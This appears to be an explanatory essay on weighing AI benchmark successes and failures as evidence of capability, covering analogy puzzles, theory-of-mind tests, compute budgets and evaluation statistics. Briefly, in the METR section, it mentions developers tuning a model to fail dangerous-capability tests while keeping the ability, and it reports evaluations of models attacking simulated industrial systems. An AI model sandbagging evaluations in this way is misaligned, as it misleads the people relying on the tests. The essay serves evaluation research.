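# Weighing AI successes and failures as evidence of capability

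## How test results are read, and the habit in dispute

Researchers learn what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do mainly by setting it tasks, scoring the answers and inferring from the score whether it has a given ability. That inference can be wrong, since a system may pass because its training data contained the answers, or fail for a reason unrelated to that ability. People disagree about how to allow for these errors. Some treat failures as the better evidence of what a system is, some give more weight to successes, and some want the same rule applied to both.

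A dispute over letter puzzles shows how the disagreement arises. In one such puzzle, the solver is told that *abc* changes to *abd* and must make the analogous change to *pqrs*. The expected answer is *pqrt*. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on four kinds of analogy problem, including letter puzzles. They reported that it was more accurate than people on three and nearly as accurate on the fourth. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then asked for the same kind of change using an invented alphabet, with some letters out of order or with symbols such as % in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and its successors did substantially worse, according to Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

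Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lack a general competence at analogy. A reader might go further and conclude that the pass was recall and that the failure shows the model's real ability. Webb and his colleagues replied that finding the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly unless they could run a program to do it. On this reading, the pass is still evidence of analogy, and the failure reflects trouble with counting. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, add that people face a similar demand but can look back at the printed alphabet, and that this difference could explain the gap. The two scores alone are consistent with either reading.

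### Training, testing and some terms

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text, adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors. Later, they train it on example answers and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, such as the result of a sum. Because nobody programs the model's abilities directly, someone has to test it after training to find out what it can do.

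Researchers usually test AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare systems. They hope to learn a system's capabilities, meaning what it can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a stricter, formal definition, under which a model has a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly.

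The "stated conditions" in this definition matter because the same model can pass or fail depending on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, computation and training that testers use to bring out the best a model can do. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its internal state in repeated steps before it answers. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps, "but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few steps, but with more computation and no other change it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. Testers may also wrap a model in a harness, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define as the code that builds its prompts, calls outside tools and keeps track of its progress. The score then measures the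 model and harness together, and the model alone might do worse.

Two more terms concern successes. Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or answers, verbatim or reworded. Memorization means that the model produces an answer by recalling stored text instead of working it out. They often occur together, but a model may retain nothing useful from a question in its training data. Mitchell also lists "approximate retrieval", Subbarao Kambhampati's term for piecing an answer together from similar questions when the exact one was never in the data. A search of the training data for exact matches would miss this, which is why altered problems appeal to testers. In an altered problem, the tester changes the names, numbers, wording or conditions of a known problem to see whether the model still solves it. The puzzles with an invented alphabet are altered problems.

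### Competence and performance

Both sides of such disputes rely on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is what the speaker does with it on a given occasion, when memory, attention and slips also play a part. Applied to machines, competence is the underlying ability to do a task, and performance is what the system does on a particular occasion. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) gives two examples of failure in language, only the second of which is evidence of missing knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim", but an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

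Psychologists tell such cases apart by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their favourite toys, which could mean that they know nothing of gravity or only that they have poor control of their hands. So researchers showed them puppet shows, which require no handling, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests they expected the objects to fall. The same procedure can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are wrong for it, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone concludes that we may feel safer in saying that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, and he wants comparisons of humans and machines to work the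 same way.

Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They illustrate it with a student who lacks an ability but passes a test of it by cheating, and another who has the ability but fails because of anxiety. Because a critic may object that "knowledge" is too human a word for a machine, they avoid it and define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance is how closely the system's behaviour meets that standard.

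An auxiliary factor is something outside the tested ability that makes an able system fail, as nerves can make an able student fail. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the well-known example of models having trouble with the letters in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to single letters, so its mistake resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. In general, the paper holds that a failure shows a lack of ability only if there is no equally good explanation compatible with the system having that ability.

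Some people dispute whether the distinction between competence and performance suits language models. Hu and Levy, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), report Katzir's objection that people recover from a slip of grammar when they have more time, whereas for a language model "further time and resources are of no use". Hu and Levy themselves propose that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings of words, and its performance in its replies to prompts. A model might thus give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied" and still choose wrongly when a tester asks which sentence is better. Katzir's objection is now weaker outside grammar, because reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do better on hard mathematics and science questions when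 testers let them write more.

The definition still has a weakness, because a defender can excuse any failure by calling the conditions less than ideal. The excuse is justified only when the defender names the obstacle and shows that the system passes once that obstacle is removed, as the babies did and Nim did not.

### Three claims that one result may support

People who argue over a test result often defend different claims. They may claim that the system can do X at least once, that it usually does X, or, most ambitiously, that it has a general method for X.

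A single success shows that a system can do a task at least once, provided the tester has ruled out a leaked answer, a lucky guess and a scoring error. Failures are only weak evidence that it can't, because a model's output commonly varies from one attempt to the next. If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A 2% success rate may be enough when the task is to find a proof that a computer can check, but it would be useless in a system that answers customers.

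A claim that a system usually does X needs a success rate, which counts successes and failures equally. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on a model's probability of solving a given problem. Below the first, which is close to zero, the problem is out of the model's reach, and above the second, which is much higher, the model solves it reliably. The higher threshold is meant to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses", and a problem that the model solves 2% of the time would fall below it. Single failures need the same caution. A model may miss one item because its output was unstable, the question was ambiguous or the scoring program misread the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats a failed item as an observation and bases a diagnosis only on the pattern across groups of similar items.

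It is much harder to establish that a system uses a general method. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a giant table of memorized sums with an algorithm for addition. The two would score alike on sums from the table, and only new sums would tell them apart. An ordinary benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of a general method, and results on altered problems are stronger evidence, for or against. Mitchell complains that almost all researchers who study benchmark performance report only accuracy. They do not repeat the prompt to see whether the answer stays the same, vary the problem, try other tests of the same ability, or investigate how the system reached its answers. Repeating the prompt helps show what a system usually does, and the other checks provide evidence about its method.

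Work by Mitchell's own group shows how poorly answers can indicate methods. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3, two other reasoning models and a group of people coloured-grid puzzles from ConceptARC, and asked for the rule behind each puzzle as well as the finished grid. When the models' grids were correct, the stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one case, o3 stated a rule that misdescribed the examples but produced the right grid by chance. When the models worked from images instead of number codes, they sometimes stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid, because they had misjudged something like its dimensions. Mitchell treats a stated rule as only a first approximation to the mechanism, but an accuracy score alone would have missed both kinds of mismatch between rule and grid.

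A failure on new items does not prove that the method is absent, either. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on small networks that learn to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face. Such a network can already contain a circuit that works for any sum, but answers it memorized earlier still interfere and lower its score on new sums until later training removes those answers.

The two sides in the dispute over letter puzzles therefore disagree less than it seems. GPT-3's score on the ordinary alphabet supports the claim that it usually solved such puzzles in that form, and the drop on invented alphabets does not change that. The drop could undermine the claim that GPT-3 had a general method of analogy, and the counting explanation matters to that claim.

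### How common the habit is

The habit in dispute is looking for a hidden reason to discount every success while taking failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf assert that this habit exists but don't count how often it occurs. They write that psychologists who study people apply the distinction between competence and performance in both directions, while researchers who study language models apply it "almost exclusively" to discount successes. Their one citation is to an essay in which the linguist Emily Bender urges readers to resist being impressed by AI. It illustrates the motive they suspect, which is a wish to restrain people who see human qualities in machines.

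Firestone had made a similar complaint in 2020, mainly about machine vision. He wrote that the distinction "almost never appears" in comparisons of humans and machines, though he gave references rather than a count. He considered it a familiar worry that machines can score well for the wrong reasons, and a less familiar one that they can score badly despite being competent. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that critics scrutinize the machine's score but seldom the human score beside it, so they compare the machine with an inflated idea of what people can do.

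*Representation in large language models* (2025), drawing on Harding and Sharadin, describes a different fault, which is that evaluators often skip the distinction and take good performance as proof of competence and bad performance as proof of its absence. If that is right, a good part of the field trusts successes too readily as well, and "almost exclusively" can be true only of writers who draw the distinction.

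Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, comes closest to a count. He drew a random sample of ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference on language processing, all of them studies of what pretrained models do. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, a model from 2018. He also traced later citations of a 2017 paper in which Jia and Liang fooled the best reading-comprehension systems of the day with automatic changes to the test passages. By 2019 newer systems had cut the error rates in half, yet prominent papers still cited the result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". This is good evidence that people keep citing failures after better systems have replaced the ones that failed. But ten papers are few, and measuring the habit itself would require sampling reports of successes and failures and recording how often the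 writers look for an alternative explanation of each. None of these authors did so.

Others report the opposite habit, of publicizing successes and excusing failures. Bowman thinks that hype is probably at its worst in company publicity and the media, but he also finds it in research, as when a prominent 2018 paper claimed human parity in machine translation and later studies showed that the claim went much too far. Mitchell says that researchers who publish negative results, herself included, are called "AI deniers" and told that their findings are not worth publishing because the systems improve so fast. She is a party to the dispute, as are Millière and Rathkopf on the other side, and neither side gives figures. The two habits can coexist, since a company announcing a model and an academic analysing its errors have reasons to lean in different directions.

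Even a well-documented habit need not be a mistake. Millière and Rathkopf say the asymmetry suggests bias only where it lacks "adequate justification". Evaluators would have good reason to check successes more closely if leaked answers caused far more misleading successes than auxiliary factors caused misleading failures.

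## The view that failures should count for more

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman responds to a claim that language models had acquired theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and know. He argues not only that successes should be checked more closely, but that a few telling failures should outweigh a high average score.

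### The popcorn bag and the moved cat

Kosinski made the claim in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). He gave models false-belief tasks, which psychologists use to find out when children grasp that a person can believe something untrue. GPT-3.5 got 93% of them right, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). Kosinski concluded that the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind. The only alternative, he thought, was that the models lack it and psychologists must rethink the tests they use on people.

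He used two types of task. In the unexpected-contents task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, cannot see inside and reads the label. The model must continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", and GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. In a version where Sam opens the bag and looks inside, it gave "popcorn" 100%. In the unexpected-transfer task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. Mark then moves the cat to a box and leaves too. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 98% that John, on returning, would think the cat was in the basket.

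Ullman changed the stories so that the character no longer had a reason for the false belief. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. When the bag was opaque but Sam could not read, it gave 98%. In another version, Sam fills the bag with popcorn and writes the label herself, and GPT-3.5 gave an 87% probability that she believed her own false label. For the cat story, Ullman had both men come back and asked about Mark, who had put the cat in the box. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought it was in the basket. Mark's belief is as easy to work out as John's, so Ullman suspected that the model had learned from many similar stories that people look for things where they are not.

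GPT-3.5 did not fail every prompt. A second prompt about the transparent bag said that Sam was delighted to find it and asked what she loves eating. GPT-3.5 rated "popcorn" more likely, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported a failure on this prompt, which Ullman traced to an accidental double space before one sentence and corrected. The extra space, a clear example of an auxiliary factor, had made "chocolate" the likelier answer. GPT-3.5 was wrong about where Mark will look for the cat, but only by 54% to 43%.

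### Ullman's three arguments

Ullman's best-known argument concerns multiplication. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly and then completely fails on 213 × 261. Its average score would be more than 99%. Ullman thinks this average is misleading, because a general algorithm for multiplying should still work when the numbers change, and the failure suggests that the machine memorized its earlier answers.

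He also wants testers to start with a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind, rather than treat both possibilities as equally likely. His reason is that people readily see faces in clouds and attribute intentions to the wind or to germs, and they may do the same with a machine that writes fluently.

His remaining argument comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who held in 1981 that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. If a sensor by a shop door triggers a recording that says "have a nice day", it isn't rude to ignore it, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words. Ullman uses this to escape Kosinski's dilemma. A false-belief task can be a good test for children, whose minds we have reason to think work in a certain way, and a poor one for a machine that may reach the same answers differently. *Re-evaluating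 Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) illustrates this with the mirror test, which an animal or child passes by touching a red dot on its own forehead after seeing it in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing itself, but the test would still be sound for children.

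### The stopped clock and Potemkin understanding

A similar argument comes from linguists who doubt that language models handle grammar as people do. A working clock shows the right time, but a stopped clock can too, so showing the right time doesn't prove that a clock works. They conclude that nobody can infer humanlike ability from success on one task.

This is logically correct but gives little guidance on how much a success should count. A stopped twelve-hour clock is right for two minutes out of 1,440, so a clock found to be right at a random moment is very probably working. The stopped clock misleads only people who choose when to look, much as an easy or familiar test misleads people about a model. A clock can also fail for an incidental reason, since one that keeps perfect time but is set an hour fast will be wrong at every check. The linguists accept a version of this point, saying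 that failing one task does not predict failure on all others.

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a more exact reason to distrust a pass. They first explain why short exams work for people. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or a supposed example, as valid or invalid, and they call the correct interpretation *f\**. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and each produces consistent mistakes. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write. An examiner can therefore pick a small "keystone set" of questions that nobody with a mistaken human interpretation would answer entirely correctly. If a person's *f* agrees with *f\** on that set, then *f* = *f\**.

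This inference holds for language models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. If they misunderstand them in other ways, a model may answer the whole keystone set correctly even though *f* ≠ *f\**. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's sham villages.

To look for it, they took a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined by classifying examples, writing new ones and editing text so that it did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft" and, when asked, said that the two words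 do not rhyme. Across all models, the reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing examples and 0.40 for editing.

The scoring makes the first of these figures look worse than it is. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classifications right, so the researchers doubled that error rate, but not the other two, to make 1 stand for chance. A rate of 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. The paper also reports a "lower bound" of 0.62 from an automated test in which models wrote questions, answered them and graded their own answers. This number is also doubled, so about 31% of the grades differed from what they should have been. The researchers call it a lower bound because a mismatch reveals a misunderstanding in either the answer or the grade, and the test misses some errors. But a one-off slip would also cause a mismatch, so the bound holds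 only if every slip counts as misunderstanding.

A larger problem is that nobody gave the same questions to people. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. But students do memorize definitions they cannot apply, and some items required specialist knowledge of game theory. Without human scores, the study cannot show how much of the gap between defining concepts and applying them is specific to machines.

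The paper's better-supported result is that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use a concept. This is a good reason to give definitions little weight, but not to discount a model's success in using the concept, which is what the definition was supposed to predict.

### When one failure outweighs a hundred passes

The multiplication example is sound only if a system could answer the easy items either from memory or by using a method, and if that method could also solve the failed item.

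The first condition clearly holds. Like the table of memorized sums, a table of all hundred products of two single digits would do as well on the easy questions as an algorithm, so those passes are almost no evidence of which one the machine has. But if the machine had answered 213 × 261 correctly, that one success would have been strong evidence for an algorithm, because there are 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers and few of the products are likely to appear in any text. So one informative item can outweigh a hundred uninformative ones, whether the machine passes or fails it.

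The second condition is easy to overlook. Many people who know long multiplication would get 213 × 261 wrong if they had to do it in their heads. They would fail because of limited working memory, and a tester could find this out by letting them write out their work.

Kosinski's tasks meet the first condition. A model could pass every unexpected-contents task by naming whatever is on the label, without considering what Sam knows. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that in a later version of the study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories to prevent recall. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. New stories rule out word-for-word recall, but a shortcut based on the label would still work on them unless some of them made the label irrelevant. Ullman's alterations make it irrelevant, so GPT-3.5's answers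 on them count for more than its answers on the originals.

Whether the alterations meet the second condition depends on why the models failed. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) investigated this for the transparent container. In their stories, a woman is delighted to find, for example, a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". The model must choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers added short pieces of text, each stating an inference the model might have missed, and ran 14 stories 20 times each.

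| What the added text states | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

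Explaining transparency made no difference. GPT-4's score rose sharply only when the text said that the woman recognized the contents. The last two wordings also made the story longer and mentioned her thoughts, but they helped much less, so those changes don't fully explain the rise. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because the wording that helped most was no closer to the standard task than the version GPT-4 had failed.

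They also conclude that the model's theory of mind was less robust than a person's. The researchers had to supply the knowledge that someone who looks into a clear container will recognize what is there, which is arguably part of theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann interpret the same results more generously. They argue that a model that has learned about the world only from text lacks knowledge of how seeing works, and that this is a different fault from being unable to represent beliefs.

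The generous reading fits GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5, but it has a weakness even for GPT-4. Once the text says that she recognizes the contents, the right answer is what is in the container, and a model could give it without considering her beliefs. The wording with "visualizes" partly controls for this because it also draws attention to the contents, and it brought GPT-4 only to 56%. For GPT-3.5, the kind of model that Ullman tested, the added help raised the score barely above chance, so the study does little to undermine his verdict on that model. GPT-4 scored just as low on the transparent container, but it would have been a mistake to extend the verdict to GPT-4 on that basis.

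Ullman originally called his alterations to the stories trivial and assumed that people would pass. Strachan and colleagues later found that people also do worse on the altered stories, although the models did significantly worse than the people. Ullman has since qualified his argument in a paper with Hu and colleagues. They warn that altered stories add other demands, such as reasoning about materials or keeping track of more people, and that a model may be "wrong for the wrong reasons". They want testers to measure human performance instead of assuming it, and to add control questions that check whether a model can cope with the extra demands.

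The question about Mark is the alteration least open to such excuses, because it is about a different man in almost the same story, with no added glass, phone call or illiteracy. But GPT-3.5 was nearly undecided about where Mark would look, so the evidence of a fixed habit is weaker than the 99% suggests.

### Whether scepticism counts twice

The presumption against theory of mind rests on a real bias, the human tendency to see minds where there are none. This bias may well lead someone who chats with a model to credit it with a mind, but it does not raise a count of correct answers. It can still influence which tests researchers choose and what they conclude from a score. The argument therefore gives more reason to distrust impressions and large conclusions than to distrust the scores.

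A tester may reasonably start out sceptical, as long as she counts her scepticism only once. Suppose she gives a model a 5% chance of having theory of mind. The model then passes a fresh test that a system with the ability is nine times as likely to pass as a system without it (a likelihood ratio of nine). She should now put the chance at about 32%, and a second, independent pass of the same kind should raise it to 81%. If she instead dismisses each pass as probable recall because models probably lack the ability, she uses her 5% twice, and no series of successes will change her mind.

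Ullman does not make this mistake with GPT-3.5. He discounts its passes because it kept giving the standard answer in stories where that answer was wrong, a reason that would hold even for someone without the presumption. Readers who adopt the presumption without doing the experiment lack this reason for discounting passes.

It is less clear what evidence he would accept from a better model. He expected future models to pass both the classic tests and his variations, and wrote that one could still deny that they had theory of mind. Here he relies on Block's argument about how a system produces its answers, so he is not counting the presumption again. The drawback is that behaviour alone could never settle the question in a model's favour, while he thinks that GPT-3.5's failures do much to settle it against the model.

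How serious that is depends on the claim. Hu and colleagues say people use "theory of mind" to mean either matching human answers about what others think or reaching those answers by the same computation as people. A model with a vast table of answers could do the first and not the second. Block's argument applies only if the claim is that the model has a humanlike method, rather than just the capability. Even then, it applies to failures as much as to successes, because the right method can still produce a wrong answer after a slip or a misread word. Hu and colleagues think tests should target the computation, and they see some promise in looking for it inside models. They mention a study that found information about true and false beliefs in a model's internal states, which they call suggestive.

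### How later models do on the altered tasks

A newer model's success on Ullman's own stories is weak evidence of capability, because the stories and the right answers have been public since 2023. Ullman foresaw this and declined to publish a program for generating more stories, fearing that developers would train on the output. Hu and colleagues call the problem "training away". They imagine a multiplication machine that adds each problem it gets wrong to its lookup table, so its score keeps rising although its method never changes. They doubt that new questions alone can solve this for commercial models that a company keeps updating, and recommend testing openly available models that stay fixed.

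de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, dealt with the published answers by writing a new story for each of the principles behind the alterations. They gave these, along with classic tests, to reasoning models from 2025 such as GPT-5 and Claude. The reasoning models were consistently more robust to changes in the wording and the task. The researchers had no full control over how the commercial systems ran, and they present the comparison as one of behaviour only.

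They think training in step-by-step reasoning made the models more reliable at finding the correct solution, rather than giving them a new kind of reasoning about minds. They draw on earlier work which argued that such training mostly helps a model produce answers it could already reach some of the time without it. If that is right, some of the old failures would have come from models that could find the answer but did so unreliably.

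Reasoning does not help on every test of theory of mind. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models that reason at length before answering with models that don't, using three benchmarks, none of them built from the altered stories. The reasoning models did better in every pairing on one benchmark and worse in every pairing on another. Results were mixed on the third, HiToM, which tests beliefs about other people's beliefs, nested up to four levels deep. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75% against 61% for GPT-4o, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 55% against 69% for DeepSeek-V3.

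Gong and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM to too much thinking, because the errors were concentrated in answers of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But they limited most models to 2,048 tokens of output, or about 8,200 characters at roughly four characters per token, so some answers may have been cut off before they were finished. This could also explain why the score of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, rose from 48% to 71% when they stopped its thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

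Gong and colleagues also removed the multiple-choice options from HiToM, and the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen model improved markedly. They take this as a sign that the models had been matching options instead of reasoning, and that the models' successes often depend on this shortcut. But since the scores rose without the options, at least some of the recorded failures came from trouble with the multiple-choice format.

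## The view that successes should count for more

In July 2020, soon after OpenAI let its first outside users try GPT-3, Gwern Branwen (2020), an independent writer and researcher, reminded them: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means generating text by picking each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. Gwern reported that when GPT-3 "failed" him, he almost always found a prompt and settings that worked, and he concluded that "the failure was mine".

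### One success against many failures

A model is unlikely to answer a hard, unfamiliar question correctly by accident, but it can fail for many reasons unrelated to the question. In an essay on GPT-3, Gwern compares this to an IQ test, which a child can hardly ace by accident but can easily fail on purpose, so the score of a child who dislikes the examiner means little. For GPT-3, he says, the question is "not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works". A single working prompt shows that GPT-3 can do the task, which no number of failed prompts can rule out.

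Repeating a failed test may provide no further evidence about a model's capability. A comment on the forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that a tester can set the model to choose the most likely token every time, so that its output never varies. A wrong answer will then recur on every run, even if sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest probability would nearly always produce a correct answer.

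Gwern's essay describes a case in which critics tested the wrong system. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for GPT-3's weaknesses by questioning AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them. Some of those successes may have been luck, because a system whose answers vary will pass some questions when a tester reruns only its failures.

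A model may also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the ability in question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had Anthropic's Mythos Preview attack a simulated industrial control system. The model did not finish because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial control systems.

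### The same model with more room to work

The strongest evidence for this view comes from models that fail at a task and then succeed at it without further training. Early users found that GPT-3 could not solve a simple maths problem in one step but could solve it as a dialogue that worked through the steps. The model does limited computation for each token, so writing out the steps lets it do more. Tools can have the same effect, as when Webb and his colleagues let a model run a program to count letters in an invented alphabet.

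AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) shows how much computation can affect results. AISI tested models on short security exercises and estimated their 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million. For around 8% of the exercises, models succeeded only with at least 10 million tokens. In a longer simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million. Long tasks are the first to exhaust a budget, so a low limit hides the successes that would be the strongest evidence of capability.

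In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in other subjects. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models compute budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size, and scores rose substantially on tests of mathematics, expert knowledge and command-line work. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget, so a defender who blames a failure there on too little computation would be wrong.

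*The Automated Understudy*, an essay critical of benchmarks, treats such gains as bought with money. It reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of reasoning puzzles in December 2024 at a cost of $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would solve one for about $5. That price is a good reason to deny that o3 was then a practical way to solve the puzzles, but not to deny that it could solve them. AISI also expects the price of a given result to fall as tokens become cheaper.

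### Why tests for dangerous abilities favour successes

People who test for dangerous abilities adopt this asymmetry on purpose. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published guidelines for such tests in March 2024. METR (2024) calls a failure "spurious" if an easy, general fix would remove it, as when a program cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds or submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Testers should fix the fault and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, has no obvious fix. Testers should try to overcome it on practice tasks, but if it recurs in the test, they should count it as a failure.

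Under the guidelines, testers should collect specific evidence of memorization before excluding a task the model did well on, and they should not use their discretion to exclude runs in a way that lowers the total score.

METR is concerned that, after the test, a thief might retrain a stolen model, or thousands of users might try prompts that the testers never thought of. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail these particular tasks while keeping most of the ability. METR therefore wants to know what someone could get the model to do with moderate extra effort, which may be more than it does now. METR describes the guidelines as reasoned guesses and concedes in its overview that they will overstate a model's capabilities if testers wrongly class real failures as spurious.

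Missing an ability is also more dangerous than raising a false alarm, because a developer can respond to a false alarm by pausing to run better tests, but if it misses an ability, it may release a model that can do serious harm. METR accordingly suggests that a developer who needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a danger threshold should keep testing until the confidence interval lies below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it.

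This is a rule about what to do, and someone can follow it while believing that the model probably lacks the ability. Suppose that missing a dangerous ability would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and let *p* be the probability that the model has it. Precautions are worthwhile when 99*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1%. A tester who puts *p* at 5% should take precautions, but she would be wrong to announce that the model has the ability, since she thinks it probably doesn't. For a company deciding whether to let a model manage its customers' accounts, wrongly assuming that the model has the ability may be the worse mistake. With the same 5% estimate, the company could reasonably assume that the model cannot do the job.

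### The Approximator's Counter

Gwern makes another argument, about real failures, which he calls the Approximator's Counter. An approximator is a system that gets close to the right answers without following exact rules. If a critic shows that an approximator falls short of an ideal standard, such as perfect logical consistency, but cannot show that it does worse at anything important in practice, the finding may discredit the standard instead of the system. Gwern cites Wittgenstein, who thought that if someone found a contradiction in arithmetic, we should conclude that arithmetic needs less certainty than we had supposed, because it had served us very well with the contradiction in it.

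He was responding to research in which models that had learned a fact in one order could not recall it in reverse. He argued that if a kind of question comes up in real life, it will also come up in the training data, and a model can learn the answer. He added that critics need to explain why anyone should care about questions that never come up.

One of the researchers replied that this overlooks new work. A scientist may need a recent or underrated discovery that appears in very few documents, and a model that handles only well-documented facts could fail to help. The reply is good because it identifies the kind of practical loss Gwern asked to see. It also explains why ordinary benchmarks would miss that loss, since people write them about topics many already care about.

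The Approximator's Counter is strongest against the claim that a flaw makes a model useless. It doesn't refute the claim that a model lacks a general method, because a system can be very useful without one.

### Successes that prove less than they seem

Gwern's first argument holds only if the model succeeded without luck or help. This is harder to guarantee when someone has searched for a prompt or an attempt that works.

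Many researchers score models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* answers to a question is correct. If *c* of a model's *n* answers are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) defends the measure because it detects abilities that a single attempt can miss.

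More tries also help a model that is guessing. A blind guesser on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, but has a 90% chance of at least one correct answer in eight tries. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) adds that mathematics benchmarks usually do not check the reasoning, so a lucky answer gets full credit. Luck matters much less when the task is to write a long proof or find a long secret string, because few wrong methods would produce either.

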